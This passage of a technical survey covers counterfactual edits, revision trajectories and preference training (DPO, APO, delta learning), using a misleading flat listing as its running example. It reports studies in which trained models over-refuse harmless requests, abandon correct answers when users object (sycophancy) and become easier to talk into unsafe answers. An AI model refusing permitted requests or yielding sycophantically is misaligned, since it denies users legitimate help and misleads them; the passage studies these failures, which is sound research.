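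Researchers tested the idea by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing all the words that editors had changed lowered a simple classifier's score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered the film review score by about 10 points but raised the Yelp score by 1.5. This pattern did not appear when the words were selected automatically using a network's attention. Human edits also worked better than edits made by the software of the time. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% when trained with human edits, 80.0% with the same number of original reviews, and between 61.8% and 78.4% with the output of four systems for reversing sentiment. Those systems were much weaker than current language models, so the gap may have closed.

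### When the edits leave something out

The two-feature model assumes that editors change everything that determines the label. Suppose instead that a review has two real signs of the writer's opinion, the verdict words ($r_1$) and what the viewer did ($r_2$), plus one spurious feature, the genre ($s$), and that a hurried editor changes only the verdict words.

| Review | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $s$ | Label |
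|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "A superb romance. I watched it twice." | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited: "A dreadful romance. I watched it twice." | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Original: "A dreadful horror film. I left early." | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edited: "A superb horror film. I left early." | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Across the four rows, $r_1$ always matches the label, while $r_2$ and $s$ each match it half the time, so a linear regression gives all its weight to $r_1$. The edits remove the weight on genre, as intended, but they also remove the weight on $r_2$. As a result, a review that just says "I left early" gets a score of 0, which favors neither label. In the two originals alone, the three features are indistinguishable. If a model trained only on those spreads its weight evenly, it gives "I left early" a score of −1/3, which is correctly negative, but it also lowers the score of every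 horror film. If the editor had changed the second sentence as well, only the genre would have lost its weight.

This is the incomplete-edit problem, which Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse for features with random noise. In their example the true features together are as strong as the spurious ones, and all the noise has variance 1. Let $a$ be the share of the true signal that lies in the features the editors change. The error is the average squared gap between a model's predictions and those of an ideal model that ignores $s$, on test data where $s$ is unrelated to the label. Solving the regressions gives

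$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with incomplete edits} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

If the edited features hold a fifth of the signal, the error is one third, twice what it would be without edits. The errors with and without edits are equal at $a = 1/2$. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but their stated definitions give one half. Below the threshold, editing hurts more by hiding good evidence than it helps by removing bad evidence.

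The same thing happens with real text. Joshi and He used a second dataset from the original study, on natural language inference, where the model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it, contradicts it or neither. They sorted the human edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was 1,400 ordinary examples. These are average accuracies over five runs:

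| Training data (1,400 examples) | Tested on word swaps | Tested on insertions | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negations. Training on replaced phrases transferred better to other types of edit, probably because this broad category overlaps with them. Training on one type of edit does not always hurt performance on others. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where 683 of 9,427 training examples were edited, training on word swaps beat the baseline on all five types of edit tested. Mixing more types of edit into a training set of fixed size raised accuracy on sentence pairs from other sources.

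### Edited examples against ordinary ones

A team with a fixed budget could spend it on new examples instead of edits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared the two for natural language inference. They trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original examples, on the same examples plus 6,600 human edits of them, and on 8,300 ordinary examples. On sentence pairs from other sources, adding the edits gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the same amount of ordinary data. One likely reason is that the edited set was less varied, because an edited sentence mostly repeats its original. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set.

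The model trained on the edited data did worse than the model trained on the originals alone, which had seen a fifth as much data, on a set of challenge examples that added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, but models often learn that "not" signals a contradiction, and the edited data strengthened that association. Joshi and He later found that a model trained on edited data scored 49.6% on these examples, against 57.5% for one trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. One cause they found was that hypotheses containing a negation word were labelled as contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals. Editors asked for the smallest change that produces a contradiction will often add "not", and thousands of such edits make the word a stronger cue for that label.

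These results fit with the gains on film reviews if edits help mainly when data is scarce and the classifier is weak. In Joshi and He's experiments on natural language inference, edited data did better than ordinary data below about 2,000 examples and worse above that. BERT did about equally well with either (60.2% with edits, 59.7% without), while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did better without edits (70.0% with, 73.8% without). The task may also matter, because an opinion runs through a whole review and an editor has to change it in several places, whereas one word can make a short hypothesis false.

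Lower cost could still make editing the better choice, but the evidence for this is limited. Joshi and He cite one study in which edits were worthwhile for question answering only if they were much cheaper than new examples, and another in which the two cost about the same.

### Looser and more varied edits

Larger edits might help if the trouble is that small ones are too alike. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite sentences with the opposite sentiment, keeping only the main things the original mentioned, such as the film and its plot. They held the training set at 8,173 sentences, 2,203 of them edited, and averaged results over 30 runs. On Amazon reviews, one version of their method reached 91.9%, beating both training without edits (90.4%) and two automatic methods that changed only a few words (90.0% and 91.0%). Minimal edits by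 people also reached 91.9%, and did better on tweets (80.3% against 78.7%).

The machine-written sentences could also differ too much from the originals. The closer ones gave slightly better results on Amazon reviews and tweets, and dropping the requirement to keep the original's subject matter lowered accuracy on nearly every test. Howard and colleagues conclude that the best distance is between a minimal edit and an unrelated sentence. In a sample of 50 of their edits, only about half had changed the sentiment, so some of the benefit may come from new wording rather than from the contrast in sentiment.

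Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, aimed for variety while keeping the edits fairly small. Their system retrieves passages with the opposite label from a large collection, then prompts GPT-3 to edit the original using words from those passages. They added 1,700 edited film reviews to a full training set and tested on short reviews from another source. Accuracy was 84.6% with no additions, 88.2% with minimal human edits, 88.4% with GPT-3 edits made without retrieved words and 90.8% with edits that used them, even though about 41% of the labels on that last set were wrong. Adding 1,700 ordinary reviews from Amazon lowered accuracy to 73.2%. A fall that large suggests a poor match between the two sources, so it is weak evidence about ordinary data in general.

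Their experiment on natural language inference bears more directly on incomplete edits. One test uses hypotheses that repeat most of the premise's words without following from it. Accuracy on it was 68.2% with no added training examples, 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided edits, and 72.6% with edits GPT-3 made using the retrieved words. New examples from a separate dataset did nearly as well, at 70.9%. Without the retrieved words, GPT-3 used negation in about twice as many edits. So a language model can repeat the same kinds of edit as a hurried crowdworker, and a team that generates its pairs by machine needs to make the edits more varied.

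### Newer tests, and tests on models that write

Three papers from 2026 have not settled the dispute. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* reports that training on validated edits raised accuracy from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited test pairs, but only from 87.2% to 88.4% on the standard test. In *Macro*, which covers several languages, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Edits from the best generator added a little, and edits from a weaker one lowered accuracy. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* found that machine-written edits generally made topic classifiers more robust but natural language inference models less robust, most consistently in English. Older work found the same split between tasks.

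All of these are still classification tasks. *COFFEQA* (2026), a study of question answering, notes that researchers have paid limited attention to such edits for fine-tuning large language models. The closest tests on models that generate text come from research on refusals, but they edit the request, whereas the damp-flat trajectory edits the answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful requests and changed only what was needed to make them harmless. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for getting documents out of the cabinet legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had no safeguards to refuse the harmful requests. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and with harmless examples mixed in, it still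 refused 71%. The model had learned to associate refusal with harmless details of the requests, such as the filing cabinet, as well as with the theft.

Training the model to answer the harmless versions fixed much of this. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 of them with training on about 22,000 ordinary instructions, combining each set with the same harmful requests. The model refused 95.8% of a set of school maths problems when trained with the ordinary instructions, but only 1.0% when trained with the edited requests. The edited requests also left the model somewhat easier to attack, with 8.0% of harmful requests getting past it on one benchmark, up from 1.4%. The two sets differ in size and origin as well as in closeness to the harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of minimal editing.

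López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, report a similar trade-off for political persuasion. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulation while still answering factual questions about the same subjects. They added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests to training data that consisted of refusals. On held-out pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. The same procedure generated the training and test pairs, the result comes from a single run, and the extra examples made the training set larger. The result shows that close pairs can help a model distinguish between two similar kinds of request. It is still unclear whether they do so better than an equal number of other harmless requests.

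### The telltale phrase

Take two listings for the damp flat that differ in two words:

> Sunny one-bedroom flat, freshly painted, £950 a month from 1 March.

> Sunny one-bedroom flat, £950 a month from 1 March.

The second listing is less misleading, so a training team might mark it as the better one. But it still doesn't mention the damp. A model that learns from many such pairs could learn only to avoid "freshly painted". It might then write "newly decorated", or use no such phrase and still leave out the damp. It might also avoid "freshly painted" for a dry flat, where the phrase is true and useful to the tenant. In the worked model, "freshly painted" is $r_1$ and the missing disclosure is $r_2$, which is the same in both listings and so can't explain why one is better.

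Classifiers for sexist and hateful posts show a version of this failure. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained such classifiers on minimal edits, many of which changed words for women or minority groups, and tested them on posts containing such words. The share of harmless posts that a BERT classifier wrongly flagged as sexist rose from 16% to 37%. It also missed fewer sexist posts (33%, down from 64%), so part of the change came from flagging more posts overall. Training only on edits to the identity words tended to produce the most false alarms, and mixing in other kinds of edit reduced them. On one test suite, however, training on edited data cut false alarms about hate speech from 24% to 8%.

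A generative model could behave differently. It has far more general training than BERT or RoBERTa, and may already associate "freshly painted" with deception when the paint covers a damp stain. If so, a narrow training pair might be enough for it to generalise beyond that case. Its task is also harder than a classifier's, because it must write a disclosure that a landlord will accept, not just recognise that one is missing.

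If the inference holds, a team should vary what the pairs change. Some could remove the sentence about damp and leave the rest alone, and others could soften it to "some character" or "occasional moisture". Other pairs could use a different defect, such as a noisy boiler or a short lease. A few should change the landlord's facts and keep the listing fixed, so that "freshly painted" is acceptable when the wall is dry and misleading when the paint covers a stain. Such a pair teaches the model to check the phrase against the facts, which a list of forbidden words can't do.

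## Preference training on successive versions of an answer

Preference training can compare each pair of adjacent versions in a trajectory (for the damp flat, $y_1$ is preferred over $y_0$ and $y_2$ over $y_1$) or only the first and last versions ($y_2$ over $y_0$).

### How DPO moves the two answers

The DPO loss comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), whose subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". The "reward" of an answer is how far training has moved its log-probability, and it gives the loss a shorter form:

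$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

Every reward starts at 0 and turns positive only if training makes the answer more probable. The difference $r(y^+) - r(y^-)$ is the margin. A small $\beta$ lets the model drift further from the frozen copy, because the log-probabilities have to change more before the loss flattens.

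Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(r(y^-) - r(y^+)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket gives equal weight to raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's, and the factor in front reduces both weights as the margin grows.

### What a revised pair isolates

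The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and each token's term depends only on that token and the text before it. If two listings open with the same sentence, the terms for that sentence are identical and cancel inside the bracket, so training acts only from the first token that differs. Shared words after that point don't cancel exactly, because their contexts differ, but they contribute less than unrelated words would. Two answers written independently usually differ within a few words, and from then on differences in length, layout or tone could each explain the preference.

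Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this leak. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points, and suppose it appears in a share $p^+$ of the preferred answers and $p^-$ of the rejected ones. Someone who guesses the preferred answer from bullet points alone, and tosses a coin when both answers or neither has them, is right with probability

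$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p^+ - p^- \rvert$$

If 70% of the preferred writer's answers and 20% of the other writer's use bullet points, someone guessing from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time, and a model can lower its loss by learning to write bullet points. Collecting more pairs from the same two writers doesn't fix this.

Curci and colleagues derive the formula for two models that write independently, but the algebra holds without independence, so the formula also covers revisions. Bullet points are useless as a cue if the reviser leaves them alone, while a note to the landlord, as in $y_2$, is a perfect cue if the reviser always appends one. Revision therefore removes many accidental differences between the answers but keeps those that come from the reviser's habits. A narrow revision also brings back the incomplete-edit problem, since anything the reviser didn't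 change can't explain the preference.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Suppose the preferred listing starts with a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one with −10.2, and that $\beta$ is 1.

| | Before training | After training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −10 | −11 | −1 |
| Rejected answer | −10.2 | −13 | −2.8 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |

The preferred listing now has only 37% of its former probability, even though the training curve looks healthy, with the margin up from 0 to 1.8 and the loss down from 0.69 to 0.15. Together, the two listings have lost about 77% of their probability to answers outside the pair, and the loss has no term for those answers.

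Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is common. In the *DPO-Shift* (2025) experiments, the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on test data. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

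The preferred answer's probability can fall even though every training step pushes it up, because both answers depend on the same parameters and a push on one also moves texts that resemble it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of lightly edited copies of the preferred answer. In a revised pair, the rejected answer is close to such a copy, so the two pushes partly counteract each other.

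Razin and colleagues produced the effect by training small models on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Their explanation uses the vector that a model stores for each token. Training raises the probability of other tokens according to how well their vectors match the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens.

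An example with invented numbers shows how this favours "Yes". The first coordinate stands for negation, with "No" at (1.0, 0.2), "Never" at (1.2, −0.3), "Nope" at (1.0, 0.1) and "Yes" at (−1.0, 0.3). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 0.5). Multiplying this difference by each word's coordinates and adding the results gives a match of −0.15 for "Nope" and 0.35 for "Yes", so "Yes" gains on "Nope". The subtraction cancels the negation that "No" and "Never" share, and because "Never" is slightly more negative, it leaves a negative first coordinate that lowers the match for other negative words.

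The same thing can happen to safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe prompt twice, ranked refusals above compliance, and broke ties with a reward model. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to increase refusals. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

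Pairs from late steps in a trajectory have the same structure. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ disclose the damp, but they differ in tone and usefulness. Training the model to prefer $y_2$ over $y_1$ could therefore make disclosure less likely, much as training on pairs of refusals made refusal less likely. Nobody has tested this for honesty, but the risk justifies including pairs such as $y_2$ over $y_0$, where only the preferred answer discloses the damp.

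Counting changed words is a poor way to find the dangerous pairs. Razin and colleagues got better results from the model's internal vectors. Add up the vectors that the model produces across the preferred answer to get $h^+$, do the same for the rejected answer to get $h^-$, and compute

$$h^+ \cdot h^- - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. When they trained on groups of 512 pairs from a standard dataset, the groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. Edit distance hardly predicted displacement at all. However, the answers in that dataset were written separately, and probably few are near-copies like those that revision produces, so edit distance may matter more for trajectories.

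For the refusal data, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but gave a smaller improvement. Filtering worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but above that refusal rates fell again. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs leaves little training data for a team with only a few hundred trajectories.

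### Revised pairs against judged pairs

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest test of revised pairs. In its method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected one in the pair. GPT-4 Turbo then acts as a teacher making minimal improvements to a student's work. It is told to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needs no correction. It reasons in writing before it revises, but only the revision goes into the pair, as the preferred answer. The researchers discarded revisions that changed the length too much.

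They built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

- **On-policy judge:** Llama answers twice and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer.
- **Off-policy judge:** other models supply the answers, most of the winners coming from models weaker than Llama.
- **Stronger preferred:** GPT-4 Turbo writes a fresh answer, which automatically beats Llama's.

The stronger-preferred set is the important control because GPT-4 Turbo writes the preferred answer there, as it does in CLAIR, but without revising another answer. CLAIR pairs shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for the on-policy pairs, 24% for the stronger-preferred pairs and 18% for the off-policy pairs. Turning one CLAIR answer into the other still took an average of 1,108 single-character edits, so the two answers differ much more than those in the minimal contrast pairs used with classifiers.

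D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on each dataset in five ways. Three of them were SFT on the preferred answers, DPO, and a paired form of KTO, a loss that compares each answer's reward with the model's overall drift. The other two were new losses, which they call Anchored Preference Optimization (APO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(r(y^+)\big) + \sigma\big(r(y^-)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma\big(r(y^+)\big) - \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

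In the worked example, where the rewards are −1 and −2.8, DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with a force of 0.14 each. APO-zero pushes the preferred answer up with a force of 0.20 and the rejected one down with only 0.05, so it mostly restores the probability that the preferred answer has lost. APO-down pushes both answers down, the rejected one with a force of 0.12 and the preferred one with 0.07, which makes sense only if the model already writes better answers than the "preferred" ones in the data.

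The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, on which Llama scored 41.45% before training. The researchers saved the model after each of 18 passes through the data. The table gives the change in percentage points for the best of the 18 saved models.

| Pairs | SFT | DPO | Paired KTO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.95 | +0.55 | +2.15 | **+7.65** | −1.05 |
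| On-policy judge | +0.65 | +4.00 | +2.45 | **+4.65** | +3.65 |
| Off-policy judge | −1.95 | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.80 | **+2.70** |
| Stronger preferred | **+2.45** | −5.00 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The CLAIR row comes close to testing whether training on revision trajectories works better than training on final answers alone. All five models started from the same parameters and trained on the same revised answers, and only SFT did so without the drafts. Adding the drafts through APO-zero raised the gain from 0.95 to 7.65 points. Adding them through DPO made no useful difference, so the drafts helped only with a suitable loss. The stronger-preferred row suggests that revision matters too, since APO-zero lowered the score when GPT-4 Turbo wrote its answers from scratch.

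The 7.65-point gain overstates the typical result, though, because it comes from the best of 18 models, chosen on the test itself. The average across all 18 was 2.93. On a second set of questions from August 2024, CLAIR's lead over the on-policy pairs shrank to 0.6 points (5.95 against 5.35). On AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended answers, the best on-policy result beat the best CLAIR result by 7.63 to 5.08. More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from trivia questions, while the score on the academic questions of MMLU fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The safest reading is that revised pairs are at least competitive with judged ones, and that a poor choice of loss can erase their benefit.

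### Steps against end points

CLAIR revises each answer only once, so it can't show whether intermediate versions help. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) directly compared training on the successive revision steps with training on the first and last versions.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated two answers to each of a set of demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and said which answer was better. A typical answer had 4.7 disliked passages. The same model then worked through the answer from beginning to end, fixing one disliked passage per step to form an improvement chain. An automatic check rejected chains that changed too much at once, leaving 277 chains with 1,303 steps in total. Full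 annotation took only slightly longer than ranking alone, at 455 seconds per pair of answers compared with 419.

The researchers rated the trained models with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
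| None (base model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final rewrite | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| First and last version | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Adjacent pairs, cut to equal number | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All adjacent pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Training on the final rewrites alone brought no improvement here. Training on pairs that matched the same rewrites with the original answers added 235 points in the human ratings, enough to win about 80% of comparisons with the SFT model. The models trained on these revised pairs had already gone through the SFT stage, so the gain is what the pairs added to SFT. The model trained on ordinary pairs is a less exact comparison because it skipped the SFT stage and used a different loss.

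The intermediate versions added very little. The model trained on all adjacent pairs scored 22 points higher than the model trained on first-and-last pairs, equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons, and the gain is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first-and-last model runs from 155 points below the best model to 52 above it. The full set also contained almost five times as many pairs. When the sets were the same size, human judges rated the adjacent pairs 8 points ahead, while the automatic judge rated them 15 points behind.

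The mathematics of DPO gives a reason to expect a small difference. At the start of training every margin is 0, so every pair pushes with the same force. Add up the pushes from the adjacent pairs of one trajectory:

$$\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_0)\big] + \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1)\big] = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_0)$$

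The middle version cancels out, leaving only the update from the first-and-last pair. The two kinds of training differ only later, when DPO gives more weight to steps whose margins have grown least. APO-down's initial update instead lowers the probability of every version except the last, so it uses the intermediate versions as examples of what to avoid.

CH-Wang and colleagues used APO-down for all their revised pairs because it did best on validation data. On CLAIR pairs, the same loss was the worst of the five. This may be because GPT-4 Turbo wrote CLAIR's preferred answers, which were probably well above Llama's level, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama rewrite its own answers. They also report that training with DPO on the stepwise pairs could degenerate catastrophically, as the work on likelihood displacement suggests it might.

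A later version is not always better. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that intermediate versions may mix styles or aims, and that they had no measure of how much each step improved the answer. Preferring $y_1$ to $y_0$, for example, rewards the stiff warning label along with the disclosure. A team can have a judge compare the two versions in each adjacent pair and drop the pairs where the judge prefers the earlier one.

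The study measures answer quality, and the annotators' complaints ranged from factual errors to wordiness. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. The study therefore does not show whether training on either kind of pair keeps a model honest in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or after further training. A rejected draft can also appear inside the preferred text, as a bad opening from which the model backtracks, but that is recovery training.

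### Learning from two weak answers

Many teams can't produce excellent final versions. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this may not matter, because a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it already writes better answers than either.

Their simplest experiment measured the number of bold section headings per answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 before training. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, while DPO with three-heading answers preferred to two-heading answers raised it to 81.1. Reversing the preference labels gave 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1. The model had learned to write more headings, and it went far beyond the number in any training answer, until almost every word was a heading. A model trained to prefer slightly more disclosure could similarly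 fill its listings with warnings.

The effect is weaker with ordinary answers. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed the answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining preferred answers lowered the average benchmark score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data behind Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used GPT-4o to rank answers from large models. They kept the prompts and the starting model, but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge to rank them. Training on these pairs raised the average score from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from the original data.

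They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier, which learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher agree with the truth. Training can help when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\epsilon > 0$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards mistakes the student already makes. The teachers' absolute quality does not appear, only the gap between them. With many dimensions and unrelated teachers, $\epsilon$ is usually close to 0. For example, a student that is 80% accurate can learn from at least 90% of teacher pairs that are 70% and 60% accurate, given more than 2,000 dimensions. A model that revises its own drafts is a worse fit for this theorem. If its revisions lean further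 towards a bad habit it already has, $\epsilon$ is positive and training strengthens the habit.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average quality gap between preferred and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from one of the next-largest models. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell during that training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour. Training on the last steps of a long trajectory, where one good answer replaces another, may carry the same risk.

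*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of models, adopted delta learning for part of its preference data. But *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first attempt that made the model less accurate until its developers switched off two mechanisms for spreading work across the network. Curci and colleagues found a more general problem when they trained a small OLMo 2 model. They kept the prompts of its preference dataset but took all the answers in each new dataset from one larger and one smaller model. The original dataset, which used answers from many models and a judge, raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the two-model datasets lowered it by 0.14 on average. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested. They blame stylistic cues of the kind their formula describes.

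For values, the more serious concern is that the two models that wrote the answers also differ in other ways. Geng and colleagues' best model became easier to talk into unsafe answers, and its average score for resisting such attacks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably explain some of the drop. But Qwen 3B was easier to manipulate than Qwen 1.5B, and training the model to prefer Qwen 3B's answers seems to have taught it both better mathematics and weaker resistance.

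Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced a similar transfer by measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Training only on the delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B's answers are preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, gave 35%. Reversing the labels gave 0.6%. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as prone to this behaviour as the smaller one, but the training data contained no clear examples of it. Removing 60,000 suspect pairs didn't help. SFT on the preferred answers alone caused less than half of the increase, so comparing them with the rejected answers passed on more of the trait.

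Blank and colleagues didn't test revised pairs, but the drafter and reviser of a trajectory can also be different models. If a small model drafts listings and a large one revises them, training may transfer the large model's readiness to give in along with its honesty about damp. Using one model for both jobs should reduce the differences between drafter and reviser. Otherwise, a team can test both models for traits such as sycophancy before building the pairs, because inspecting the pairs may not reveal those traits.

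## Training on written-out edit sequences

With a preference pair, the model must infer how two texts differ, whereas an edit sequence states the changes explicitly and the model learns to write them. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with an unusual target, so it needs no rejected answer or frozen copy of the model. But it does need a record of the edits, and most datasets contain only a bad text and a good one.

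### From two versions to a list of edits

The usual way to fill the gap is edit distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning one text into another by deleting, inserting and replacing words. Shorten the damp-flat listing to "Freshly painted bedroom" and the honest version to "Bedroom gets damp", and ignore capitals. Let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of turning the first $i$ words of the draft into the first $j$ words of the revision. Then

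$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + c_{\text{del}} \\ D(i,\,j-1) + c_{\text{ins}} \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + c_{\text{rep}}\,[s_i \neq t_j] \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ and $t_j$ are the $i$th word of the draft and the $j$th word of the revision. The square bracket is 1 if the words differ and 0 if they match, so keeping a word is free. Dynamic programming fills in a table of these values from the top left, and each cell depends only on the cells above it, to its left and diagonally between them. In the table below, deletions and insertions cost 1. The first number in each cell applies when a replacement also costs 1, and the second when it costs 2.

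| | (nothing) | bedroom | gets | damp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| freshly | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| painted | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 5 |
| bedroom | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 4 |

Tracing the route with the lowest total back from the bottom right gives the edits. When a replacement counts as 1, the route replaces "freshly" with "bedroom", "painted" with "gets" and "bedroom" with "damp", for a total of 3. This route doesn't keep the only word the two sentences share, because keeping it would take two deletions and two insertions. When a replacement counts as 2, keeping the word gives a lower total, so the route deletes "freshly painted", keeps "bedroom" and inserts "gets damp", for a total of 4.

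Both lists produce the same sentence, but the second looks like the work of a sensible editor and the first looks like nonsense. The difference comes only from a number the programmer picked. Liu and colleagues run the algorithm under different cost settings (for example, raising the cost of an insertion from 1 to 3), so a single pair of texts can yield several edit sequences to train on.

Reid and Neubig (2022), in *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, put the underlying problem in a formula. If $X$ is a whole history of versions, the probability of a finished document is the sum over every history that could have ended in it:

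$$p(x_N) = \sum_{X \text{ ending in } x_N} p(X)$$

Training on an edit sequence raises one term of this sum. Edit distance picks the term by cost, whatever the writer really did.

### Histories that people left behind

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of an article, and software projects keep every saved change to their code. Reid and Neubig collected about 2.5 million successive revisions from English Wikipedia and 2.3 million from 700 Python projects, along with the short notes that editors attach to their changes. These records contain real intermediate versions in order, but no keystrokes, so Reid and Neubig used edit distance to infer the word-level edits between one saved version and the next.

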